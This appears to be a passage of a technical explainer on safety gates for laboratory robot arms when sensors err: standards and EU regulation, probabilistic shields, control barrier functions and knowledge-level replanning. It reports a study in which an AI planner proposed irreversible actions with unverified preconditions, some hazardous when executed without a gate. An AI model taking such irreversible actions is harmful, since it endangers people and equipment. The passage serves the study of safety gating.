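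Starting a new check every second wouldn't help, because each result would still be based on the scene 20 seconds earlier. A faster arm motor would save at most 0.3 seconds. The model can still be used to check conditions that people can't change quickly, if something else, such as the light curtain, protects the people.

ISO 10218 now includes speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows or stops as someone approaches. The required distance includes the robot's own travel, because the arm may be moving towards the person. Even at a low speed of 0.25 metres per second, an arm would travel 5 metres before the slow model produced its answer.

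### AI inside safety functions

IEC 61508 gives little guidance on using a learned model in a safety function. IEC's *EN 61508-5:2010* (2010) belongs to the second edition, which came out before deep learning was common. That edition's software tables list AI for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, but they do not cover a model that interprets camera images. IEC has been working on a third edition. Adding a table would not be enough, because reviewers can trace each piece of code in conventional safety software to a written requirement, and nobody can do that for the millions of parameters in a trained model.

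ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The centrifuge with an AI planner and a wired interlock is an example of the second case, but if a vision model determines no_hand_in_reach, the first also applies. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods would give enough assurance for Class III.

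A technical report contains guidance but no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim conformity with it. ISO/IEC's TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to provide requirements, which will appear in Part 1. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series keeps the scope of the earlier report and also considers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

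### The EU machinery regulation

The European Union's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four industry associations asked for at least 24 more months before the AI provisions took effect, and the European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay. A revised request in early 2026 dropped AI and asked only for more time on cybersecurity. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record that in April the Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity requirements either. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the treatment of AI in machines but not the machinery regulation's starting date.

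Under the machinery regulation, a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers must set the limits of each safety function in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must keep to their defined task and movement space. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

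The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers models that stay fixed after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that most deployed models are of this kind. It favours an interpretation based on a system's capabilities as well as when it learns, which could include them. The Commission's non-binding guide to the regulation was still in draft in April 2026.

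An AI-based person detector would probably need assessment by a notified body whether or not it counted as self-evolving. A second list in the regulation includes every protective device designed to detect people, as well as logic units that ensure safety functions, which would probably cover a gate sold as a product. According to the European Commission's minutes, manufacturers may assess these products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards (officially recognised European ones) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation for occupational risks, reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the regulation.

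The July amendment changes how the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to machines. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data governance and human oversight, will now apply through the machinery regulation. The Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. A system performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for convenience, automation or ordinary quality control. The provider determines that purpose, so the same slot-checking model could be a safety component in one product and a convenience in another. The UK government considers that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk threshold, according to *Published Replacement EU Act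 Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy.

The machinery regulation exempts machines designed specially for temporary research use in a laboratory. But it treats anyone who builds a machine for their own use as a manufacturer, and it counts several machines that work as one unit as a single machine. A hospital that permanently combines a purchased robot arm and centrifuge could therefore become responsible for the combined machine's safety.

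### Reading a certificate

The word "certified" on an AI camera can mean several things. The certificate may cover only the electronics and their self-tests, in which case it gives the chance of a breakdown but not how many hands the model misses. It may cover the manufacturer's development process. Or the certified part may be a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot, while an AI model beside it slows the arm earlier to avoid needless stops. A model error can then cause delays, but it can't keep the scanner from stopping the robot.

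A certificate that supports no_hand_in_reach would have to cover the whole function, including the trained model's ability to detect people. It would need to state the performance level, the response time, the smallest body part detected, the range, and the limits on lighting, clothing and obstruction. It would also have to name the model version, because retraining can change which hands the model misses without changing the camera, the wiring or the published failure rate. Evidence for one version therefore does not automatically carry over to the next.

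## What can be guaranteed when the state is known only with error?

Functional safety standards deal mainly with broken parts, but a working sensor makes errors too. Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving how a system behaves, can account for those errors by replacing "the rotor has stopped" with a set of states the rotor might be in, or with a probability for each state. They then prove properties of the gate's decision. Every such proof assumes something about how large or frequent the errors are.

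### Knowing a condition

*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1999) expresses this in logic. In the situation calculus, a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. Each action has a precondition axiom, which states when the action is possible in the world. The robot's information is a separate set of situations that it considers possible, and by definition it "knows" a condition if the condition holds in all of them.

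A sensor reading shrinks this set. If the sensor's error never exceeds c, a reading of x leaves only the situations in which the true value is between x − c and x + c. Suppose the hinge sensor is never more than 5 degrees off, and the lid counts as open above 80 degrees. A reading of 86 means the lid is between 81 and 91 degrees, so lid_open is guaranteed. It isn't guaranteed after a reading of 84, because the lid could be at 79 degrees. Each noisy movement enlarges the set by its own error bound.

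A hard bound on sensor error makes poor use of repeated readings. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a sensor with an error of up to 2 gives many readings between 2.8 and 3.1. The readings show only that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8, and more readings near 3 don't narrow that range. Bacchus and colleagues therefore give each possible situation a weight and each reading a likelihood. The degree of belief in a condition is the total weight of the situations where it holds, divided by the total weight of all possible situations.

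In simple cases this gives the same result as the Bayes filter described earlier. The results differ when a reading depends on something besides the quantity of interest. Suppose a robot can detect a book only if the light is on, and the light is initially judged as likely to be on as off. If the robot detects the book, the light must be on. An update that uses only the fact "the book is in the room" leaves the probability that the light is on at 50%. Hand detectors depend on light in the same way. "No hand detected" is weak evidence in a dark room, and a model that leaves out the light will give that reading too much weight.

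### Partially observable Markov decision processes

Most recent work uses a model that is easier to compute with, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of

- a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations O;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- observation probabilities Z(o | s), the chance that the sensors output o when the state is s.

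"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the controller receives the observation o but not the state s. If it received s, the model would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

The controller keeps a belief b(s) and updates it with a Bayes filter that covers any number of states and allows for the effects of actions. After action a and observation o, it calculates

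u(s′) = Z(o | s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

where the sum runs over all states s, and then divides each u(s′) by their total. Suppose the rotor may be stopped, coasting or driven by the motor, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The arm waits ten seconds, in which a coasting rotor has a 25% chance of stopping. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The camera program then outputs "stopped", which it does for 98% of stopped rotors, 10% of coasting ones and 1% of driven ones. The new belief is about 0.950, 0.048 and 0.002.

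A shield is a gate computed from such a model to allow only actions that meet a stated safety property. Computing one directly for a POMDP is hard because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. The probability of each possible camera image in each state is also practically impossible to write down. The next two methods avoid both problems by computing a shield as if the state were known, then adapting it for uncertainty about the state.

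### Conformal shielding

Conformal prediction replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that has a stated chance of containing the correct one. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use this method to build a safety shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*.

The method needs n calibration images with known true states, none of them used in training. Each image gets a score for how badly the classifier did. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true state. The engineer chooses a permitted miss rate α, sorts the scores, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. For a new image, the prediction set contains every state whose score would be no higher than the cutoff. The guarantee is

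P(true state is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The classifier's probabilities need not be accurate, but poor ones make the sets larger.

For each state and action, a program calculates the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps after that action. The shield for a known state permits the action if this probability is at most a limit λ. The conformal shield permits an action only if the shield for a known state permits it in every state in the prediction set.

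Suppose there are 99 calibration images of the rotor and α is 5%. The cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.90, the set contains every state that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.10. Loading is safe only when the rotor has stopped, and waiting is always safe.

| Image | Stopped | Coasting | Driven | Prediction set | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | stopped | load, wait |
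| B | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | stopped, coasting | wait |
| C | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 | stopped | load, wait |

A gate that acted on the most probable state would load in all three cases, whereas the conformal shield waits in case B. If the rotor in image C is coasting, the shield makes a false accept, which is one of the misses that α allows. With α at 1%, the cutoff would be the largest of the 99 scores. If that score were 0.97, the set for image C would include "coasting" and the arm would wait.

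Coverage is an average over all images, so, like average accuracy, it can be high even if the sets miss every turning rotor. Calibrating separately for each true state solves this but needs enough images of each. A miss rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 images per state. With fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of calibration scores, so the set has to contain every state and the arm never loads.

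### The taxiway study

Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that steers along the centre line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot with a camera stood in for the aircraft and supplied 5,500 images, 15% of which were used for calibration. A neural network sorted each image into one of five positions across the taxiway and one of three headings, giving 15 states. At each step the aircraft could go straight, left or right. It failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far, and it was "stuck" if the shield permitted no action.

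They calculated the probability of each outcome over up to 30 steps, with coverage set at 95%, 99% or 99.5%, and compared the results with those of a shield that used only the network's single best answer. Higher coverage made failures rarer but produced larger sets, so the aircraft got stuck more often. At 95% coverage, it rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with the comparison shield. At the two higher settings, it completed fewer runs than with the comparison shield, and failures fell partly because some runs ended early when the aircraft got stuck.

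The paper discusses two safety guarantees. The local one is that, with probability at least 1 − α, a single permitted action would leave the aircraft in a position from which some series of later choices keeps the risk within λ, assuming perfect perception from then on. Scarbro and colleagues aim for this guarantee but have not proved it, because their calibration images don't follow the same distribution as those a shielded aircraft would encounter.

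They did prove a global guarantee, but only for perfect perception. If the aircraft starts in a safe state, always takes permitted actions and can never get stuck, its chance of reaching an unsafe state within m steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵐ

With λ = 0.1 over 30 steps, the limit is 96%, which rules out very little. Scarbro and colleagues give an example that reaches it exactly, so no proof can lower the limit in general. No proof yet covers a whole run with an imperfect camera and a conformal shield.

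### Interval POMDP shielding

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a guarantee for whole runs with imperfect perception. Their method estimates each observation probability Z(o | s) from labelled data and gives it a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, which is valid for any sample size. For example, if the camera program misreads none of 300 coasting rotors as stopped, the 95% interval for that error rate runs from 0 to 1.2%.

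All the intervals have to be right at once. With three states and three outputs there are nine rates, so an engineer who wants 95% confidence overall can divide the 5% chance of error among them. This raises the upper limit in the example to 1.9%, or to 3.0% with 16 states and 16 outputs.

Because the observation probabilities are uncertain, the same readings are compatible with many beliefs. The shield keeps an envelope, a set of beliefs that is certain to include all of them if the intervals are right. In an example with two states, which could be "stopped" and "turning", the probability of "stopped" starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the rotor has stopped and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is turning. The least favourable combination gives

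0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the most favourable gives 0.87. The shield permits an action only if its probability of being safe is at least a threshold β under every belief in the envelope. With β at 0.6, it blocks the load, although most of the range is above 0.6. With more states, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to track, so the shield uses linear programming to calculate a simpler and somewhat larger set. This can add false blocks, but it can't leave out a possible belief.

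Let γ be the chance that an action which is safe in the true state keeps the system within a chosen safe set for one more step. The guarantee is that, with the chosen confidence in the data, the system stays in the safe set for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks. Only the envelope shield has the guarantee. A sampling shield tracks up to 500 possible beliefs and may miss the worst one. A single-belief shield treats the estimated error rates as exact. A memoryless shield uses only the latest observation. The fifth, an earlier design by Carr and colleagues, tracks which states are possible but not how probable they are. The tasks were taxiing (16 states, 16 observations), avoiding obstacles on a grid (50 states, 3 observations), balancing a pole on a cart (82 states, 82 observations), and crossing a grid with limited fuel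 (344 states, 29 observations).

Each entry below gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. Each shield uses the threshold that gave it the fewest failures, and the observation probabilities vary at random within their intervals.

| Task | Envelope | Sampling | Single belief | Memoryless | Possible states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 25.5 / 21.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 |
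| Obstacles | 5.5 / 80.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 16 / 52.5 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| Pole | too slow | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Fuel | too slow | 0 / 100 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 97.5 | too slow |

On the pole task, one observation almost identifies the state, so the choice of shield hardly matters. On the obstacle task, each observation fits many states, and the two shields on the right avoid failures by blocking nearly every run. The envelope shield fails less often than the single-belief shield on both tasks where it could run, but gets stuck more often. On the taxiing task, the single-belief shield completes 63% of runs and the envelope shield 53% when thresholds are chosen to maximise completed runs. On the fuel task, the memoryless shield completes 97% of runs at a loose threshold and fails in the other 3%.

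A separate taxiing test included the conformal shield, using the camera data from its original study. At its strictest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. At its loosest setting, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. None of these results would be acceptable for an arm working near people. A shield can't recover information that the camera didn't capture, so a sensor on the rotor would help a laboratory more than a better shield.

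### Safety margins for continuous motion

An arm moving near an obstacle has to choose a speed at every moment, which a short list of states and actions describes poorly. Control engineers use a function h(x) of the state x that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a minimum clearance. It is a control barrier function if some command u can always satisfy

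F(x) + G(x)u ≥ −κ(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. F(x) is the part that doesn't depend on the command, and G(x)u is the part that does. The function κ is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so the clearance may shrink quickly when it is large but not at all once h reaches zero.

The controller has only an estimate x̂ of the state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, assume that the estimate is never off by more than ε and strengthen the condition to

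F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −κ(h(x̂))

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast F, κ(h) and G can change with the state, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. If a controller always satisfies this inequality and the bound ε is right, the true state stays safe.

Suppose the arm approaches the centrifuge lid at speed v, must stay 5 centimetres away, and has κ(h) = 2h. F is zero and G is constant, so the condition reduces to v ≤ 2(d − 0.05 − ε), where d is the estimated distance in metres. At an estimated 25 centimetres, the arm could move at up to 0.4 metres per second with a perfect sensor. An error bound of 4 centimetres lowers this limit to 0.32, and a bound of 20 centimetres stops the arm.

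In more complicated systems, a large ε can leave no command that satisfies the inequality. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a slack term, which lets the controller violate the condition at a high penalty. This keeps the software running but gives up the guarantee when the estimate is worst. A safety gate should stop the arm instead, if stopping is safe. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses the same problem for machines with limited motor power by adding a margin for estimation error to the predicted path of a backup manoeuvre, so that a safe command always exists.

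Several later designs are alternatives to the 2020 one. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested a version of the 2020 design on a Segway with a stereo camera. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) replaces the error term with adjustable constants. Larger constants give stronger guarantees in theory, but very large constants make the commands change sharply after tiny changes in the estimate.

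Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, found that filters which add a margin to a single estimate tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Filters that require one command to be safe for every possible state can cause hesitation in front of an obstacle, because some of those states require passing on the left and others on the right. Their own filter uses the worst case for F and the estimate for G. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network.

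They simulated 1,000 flights of a small drone with each filter. At the larger of two reported error levels, an ordinary control barrier function led to collisions in 17.7% of flights, and the versions with adjustable constants led to collisions in 3.8% to 15.7%. Neither new filter led to any collisions. They also tried the learned filter on a four-legged robot that underestimated its distance travelled by up to 18% and had a 15-centimetre error added to its sideways position. The robot collided in three of ten trials with the ordinary function and in none of ten with the learned filter. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 26%, and the learned filter has no formal guarantee.

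### When the assumptions fail

Conformal coverage, like a classifier's probabilities, depends on how often each state occurs, so a new planner that changes those frequencies can lower it. If the prediction set contains the true state for 99% of stopped rotors and 60% of coasting ones, coverage is 97% when 95% of the rotors have stopped, but about 80% when half are coasting. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images while the shield is running, recalibrating and repeating. They have not tested this, and each recalibration changes the shield's decisions, which changes the images collected next.

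Interval shielding avoids this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each state. If the planner encounters coasting rotors more often, the camera still misreads the same fraction of them. But this holds only if the error rates are about the same throughout each state. If "slot full" covers both clear and black tubes, and the camera mostly misreads the black ones, its error rate for "slot full" depends on which tubes the planner chooses.

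The intervals account for the limited number of images but not for changes in the laboratory, such as a new lamp, which could push an error rate far outside its interval. Persistent errors, such as those from glare, are also a problem because the POMDP treats each observation as independent evidence about the state. An engineer can make glare part of the state, but this doubles the number of states and requires labelled images with and without glare.

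Both shields also assume that the transition probabilities are correct. Suppose the model gives zero probability to a turning rotor under an open lid, because the lid lock is supposed to prevent it. If the lock fails, no number of "turning" readings can raise that probability, because the update multiplies each reading's likelihood by zero. Models should therefore give every physically possible fault some probability. Human behavior is harder to model than a rotor's, since nobody knows exactly how likely a technician is to reach into the workspace in the next second.

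The guarantee from a control barrier function depends on the error bound ε. A camera that is usually accurate to within 2 centimetres but occasionally mistakes a reflection for the lid has no useful ε. If a bound holds only 99% of the time, a controller that recalculates its command ten times a second would lose the guarantee about once every ten seconds on average.

### Long runs and empty sets of actions

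Per-step guarantees weaken quickly over a long run. If a prediction set contains the true state 95% of the time and misses are independent, the chance of 30 correct sets in a row is 21%. At 99.5% coverage, it is 86%. A miss leads to a dangerous action only if the omitted true state would have blocked that action, so the chance of an accident during the run may be much lower than the chance of a miss, but the coverage guarantee alone doesn't establish that.

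The interval guarantee has the same weakness. In the taxiing task, with γ at 1 and β at 0.95, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps was 36%, while 66% of the simulated runs avoided failure. For the laboratory arm, guaranteeing a 99% chance that none of 1,000 loads is dangerous would require a β of about 0.99999.

Some limits remain even when the state is known exactly. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that the common method of limiting how much risk each action adds does not limit the total risk. They also prove that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit without sometimes interfering with a planner that would have stayed within it anyway. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each room offers one action that always causes an accident, and the probability of an accident must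 not exceed 50%. A planner that takes the dangerous action in only one room stays within the limit, but one that takes it in both always has an accident. The shield's decision depends only on the room the robot entered, so it has to block the action in at least one room, even for a planner that would have taken it only there.

Making every step stricter enlarges the set of possible states, and there may then be no action that is safe in all of them. On the taxiway, an aircraft at the far left and pointing left must turn right, while one at the far right and pointing right must turn left. If the prediction set contains both states, the shield permits no action, and a moving aircraft needs another safe response, such as braking. The arm can usually wait, so a large set mostly just delays it. Waiting may resolve the doubt about a coasting rotor, but if the camera can't distinguish a black tube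 from an empty slot, the arm will wait until it gets that information from another source.

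## When must a gate take a fresh measurement before it acts?

When sensor data doesn't show whether a slot is empty, the arm can often get more evidence, for example by moving its camera or asking a technician. But every measurement takes time, and some require the arm to put down what it is holding. Requiring new evidence before every movement would make the gate slow and could even get it stuck, but without any such requirement the arm would act on guesses. How much checking the gate should require depends mainly on whether the arm could undo a mistaken action and how long earlier readings stay valid.

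### "Undecided" as a truth value

A three-valued state records each predicate as true, false or undecided. If no camera has looked at slot 3, slot_empty is undecided for that slot. A gate that blocks only when a precondition is known to be false will allow the slot to be loaded, but a gate that requires every precondition to be known true will not. The two rules are identical when there are only two truth values, so the difference is easy to overlook.

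A predicate can also become undecided after a measurement if the reading was inconclusive or is too old. An engineer can also derive the three values from a belief. With the threshold from the earlier cost calculation, slot_empty would count as true above 0.9999, false below some much lower limit, and undecided in between.

### Planning with incomplete knowledge

PKS (Planning with Knowledge and Sensing), a planner from 2002, represents its knowledge in databases instead of a single model of the world. It stores negative facts explicitly and makes no closed-world assumption. In *Extending Knowledge-Level Contingent Planning for Robot Task Planning*, Petrick and Gaschler apply it to a robot that moves drink containers between tables. Fast movement requires knowledge that nothing can spill, so the robot lifts each container to sense its weight. The result arrives only during execution, so the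 plan needs a branch for each outcome. Two containers give four possible paths, and another example with four bottles gives 16.

The K-replanner, described in Bonet and Geffner's *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, avoids this growth. It stores "known true" and "known false" as separate facts, so a predicate is undecided when neither holds. The planner assumes that each future measurement will give whatever result suits its plan. The robot follows the plan only until the next real observation, and replans if that observation contradicts the assumption. One of the paper's test puzzles hides 18 coloured balls on a grid and has more than 10⁴⁵ possible starting states, far too many for a plan with a branch for each.

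Bonet and Geffner's K-replanner makes assumptions only while planning. Before the robot acts, every precondition of the action must be known to be true. Bonet and Geffner acknowledge that optimistic planning can still be a bad idea when the robot can't back up. Their method also treats known facts as permanently known. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton et al., 2025) uses a vision-language model to fill in a similar three-valued state, and the robot opens drawers or looks into cups to settle undecided predicates. Its planning model likewise assumes that observations are correct and that knowledge does not expire. A safety gate can't take either assumption for granted.

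A more permissive tradition goes back to FF-Replan, which popularized online replanning, according to *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014). Under the acting rule associated with it, the robot may act on an assumption unless known information contradicts it.

### Separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, combine the two approaches in asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR). Their example is a rover that maintains an unstaffed lunar base. A power module has failed, and the spare in the inventory turns out to be unusable. The only working modules are in live equipment, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The rover therefore needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes to arrive, and Earth will soon set.

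| Acting rule | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan rule | No precondition known to be false | No precondition known to be false |
| K-replanner rule | Every precondition known to be true | Every precondition known to be true |
| AKR | No precondition known to be false | Every precondition known to be true |

Under AKR, the rover may reach for a spare where the inventory lists it, because it loses only seconds if the shelf is empty. If the attempt fails, the gate requires a measurement before the rover relies on the same assumption again. The rover may not remove the live module until it has received approval and confirmed every other precondition.

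AKR also separates trusted knowledge, such as surveyed equipment positions, from the inventory record. The planner can use the inventory to make guesses, but only trusted knowledge and measurements can set the gate's three-valued state. After each action, sensors classify every intended effect as verified, refuted or unverified. An unverified effect makes its predicate undecided, even if the predicate had a value before. This would prevent the centrifuge error with the jammed tube, because slot_empty would become undecided instead of true if the camera couldn't confirm that the tube had come out.

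Huang and colleagues call an action irreversible if, after it is carried out with true preconditions, no series of reversible actions can restore the earlier state. By that definition, loading a tube is reversible, because the arm can lift the tube out again. But loading into a full slot may break two tubes, and loading with a hand in the way may injure someone. The definition omits these cases because Huang and colleagues assume that a reversible action with a false precondition aborts without changing anything. That assumption is reasonable for reaching towards an empty shelf. A laboratory should instead classify each action by the worst that could happen if a precondition were false, which makes loading irreversible.

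Even actions with true preconditions can go wrong in ways the robot can't undo. The simulated rover dropped items in 10 of 196 pick and place actions. In five runs, an item ended up on the ground, where the rover couldn't pick it up.

### The cheapest set of measurements

When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, AKR looks for the cheapest measurements that would settle all of them. If U is the set of undecided preconditions and t is the current time, the cost is

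c*(U, t) = min Σ c(σᵢ)

where c(σᵢ) is the time that measurement σᵢ takes. The minimum runs over all sequences of measurements that together cover U and that can each start before their deadline. Suppose the gate has just restarted, and lid_open, rotor_stopped and slot_empty are all undecided.

| Measurement | Time | Decides |
|---|---|---|
| Lid switch | 0.1 s | lid_open |
| Rotor sensor | 1 s | rotor_stopped |
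| Overhead picture | 3 s | lid_open, slot_empty |
| Series of close-ups | 6 s | rotor_stopped, slot_empty |

The rotor sensor and the overhead picture together settle all three preconditions in 4 seconds. The lid switch is the fastest sensor, but combining it with the close-ups would take 6.1 seconds. With so few preconditions, the software can try every combination of measurements. If one answer had to come from a technician who was about to go home, the software would need to ask that question first.

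Huang and colleagues prove that no other method relying only on verified knowledge can settle the preconditions in less time, unless an ordinary action happens to reveal the answer. In the simulated rover runs, AKR required measurements before irreversible actions 19 times. In 17 of these cases it needed only the minimum, a single 5.7-second reading of a serial plate. The other two took more than 150 seconds each, against a theoretical minimum of 65, because AKR considers only measurements and an ordinary action might have revealed the answer sooner.

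Sometimes no combination works, for example because Earth has set. The rover then stops and reports which action it can't safely take.

### What the safety proof assumes

AKR's main theorem is that no irreversible action starts while one of its preconditions is false, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. In the proof, the gate's state starts out correct because the trusted knowledge is correct. Every later measurement writes a true value or "undecided", and predicates that no action affects keep their values. The state is therefore still correct when the gate decides, so any precondition the state lists as true is true.

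This argument requires trust in the sensors instead of the planner. It holds only if every conclusive measurement is right and actions change only what their descriptions list. Before every action, the gate must take a new reading of any conditions that can change on their own, such as whether a breaker has tripped, and nothing may change between that reading and the start of the action. The theorem also covers only preconditions that somebody wrote down.

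### The simulated rover

Huang and colleagues compared the three rules in randomised trials of sixteen repair and delivery missions. The researchers used a conventional search program to produce the plans, and varied the error rates of the plans, the inventory and the observations. They tested each rule in 28 settings, with 1,000 trials in each.

With correct observations, AKR took no hazardous action in 21,000 trials, even when every inventory entry was false or every plan with an irreversible action was faulty. The K-replanner rule took none either, so allowing AKR to guess before reversible actions did not make it less safe. The trials were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the result mainly confirms that the software implements the rule correctly.

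The FF-Replan rule led to a hazardous action in about 7% to 8% of trials at most settings, and in 4.5% when every inventory entry was false. Replays of all 2,033 hazardous trials showed what the gate had known about the false precondition:

| State of the false precondition | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had ever checked it | 1,405 | 69% |
| A check had been inconclusive | 616 | 30% |
| A false inventory entry supplied it | 12 | 0.6% |

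None of the false preconditions came from the injected planning faults. The planner usually left out the measurement because the rule didn't require one. Without injected faults, it produced 1,938 plans with an irreversible action, and only 48 of them included a measurement before that action. Treating "undecided" as a reason to block would have prevented nearly all of these accidents, while better inventory records would have prevented very few.

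A smaller set of runs used a physics simulation, with the AI model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner. In 58 runs under AKR, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the experimenters inserted four more such proposals. AKR blocked all 23 until it had the evidence. Under the FF-Replan rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of those eight, the rover handed over cargo at an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground.

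### When observations are wrong

The physics simulation also showed how often the theorem's main assumption fails. Of 5,537 sensed values, 40 disagreed with the simulator's true state, an error rate of 0.72%. Most of the sensed values were serial-plate readings, which were wrong 0.57% of the time. Readings of whether the gripper was holding something were wrong in 3 of 64 cases (4.69%), but with so few readings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

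In the randomised trials, AKR took no hazardous action at error rates from 0.1% to 2%. It took a hazardous action in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5%, and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. These figures are much lower than the error rates because an error causes harm only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true. But the trials drew each error independently, and real errors often share a cause, such as glare. None of the tests used a physical rover.

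Under AKR, a single reading also counts as proof. If the centrifuge's rotor sensor were wrong 0.72% of the time, then with the same prior as before, the rotor would still be turning after about 1 in 2,600 "stopped" readings, well above the earlier limit of 1 in 10,000. A laboratory could keep AKR's rules but count rotor_stopped as known only after two different sensors agree.

### The cost of caution

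On nine of the missions, Huang and colleagues ran each rule 27 times in the physics simulation. The last row compares each run with the fastest successful run on the same mission.

| | AKR | K-replanner rule | FF-Replan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median ratio to the fastest run | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

AKR and the K-replanner rule each spent 40 seconds in total on required measurements before irreversible actions. The K-replanner rule spent another 69 seconds on measurements before reversible actions, but most of its delay came from the extra movements that came with these measurements. The median run had 32 physical actions under the K-replanner rule and 24 under AKR.

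Under AKR, a short measurement can also take a long time because of the movements it requires. In one delivery, a 5.7-second reading required an empty gripper, but the rover had already picked up the cargo. Putting the cargo down, taking the reading and picking it up again took about eight minutes. A planner given the gate's measurement requirements in advance can schedule those measurements before the gripper is full.

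The mission clock stopped while the AI model was working, so these times leave out a long delay. The model's planning took a median of 744 seconds per run under AKR and 1,080 seconds under the K-replanner rule. A question about a camera image counted as 0.02 seconds but took a median of 18.5 seconds, more than three times as long as reading a serial plate. Including the delay could change which set of measurements takes the least time.

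Three-valued evidence also leaves many checks inconclusive. Only 41% of checks were conclusive after removing a module, and 68% after picking something up. In return, conclusive judgements were wrong only 0.26% of the time across all actions.

Demanding proof before every action can even cause deadlock. With correct observations, 328 trials under the K-replanner rule reached the limit on planning calls. In 319 of them, the gate couldn't determine whether the gripper was empty or what it held. Reading a serial plate required an empty gripper, and identifying a held item required a place known to be free. The rover couldn't put the item down without proof that a place was free, and it couldn't get that proof while its gripper might be full. An exhaustive search found no way out in 29 of 30 such states. AKR avoided the problem by letting the rover put the item down on a support that might be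 occupied. A laboratory arm holding a glass tube shouldn't do this, so it would be better to reserve a rack position that only the arm uses and that has its own sensor.

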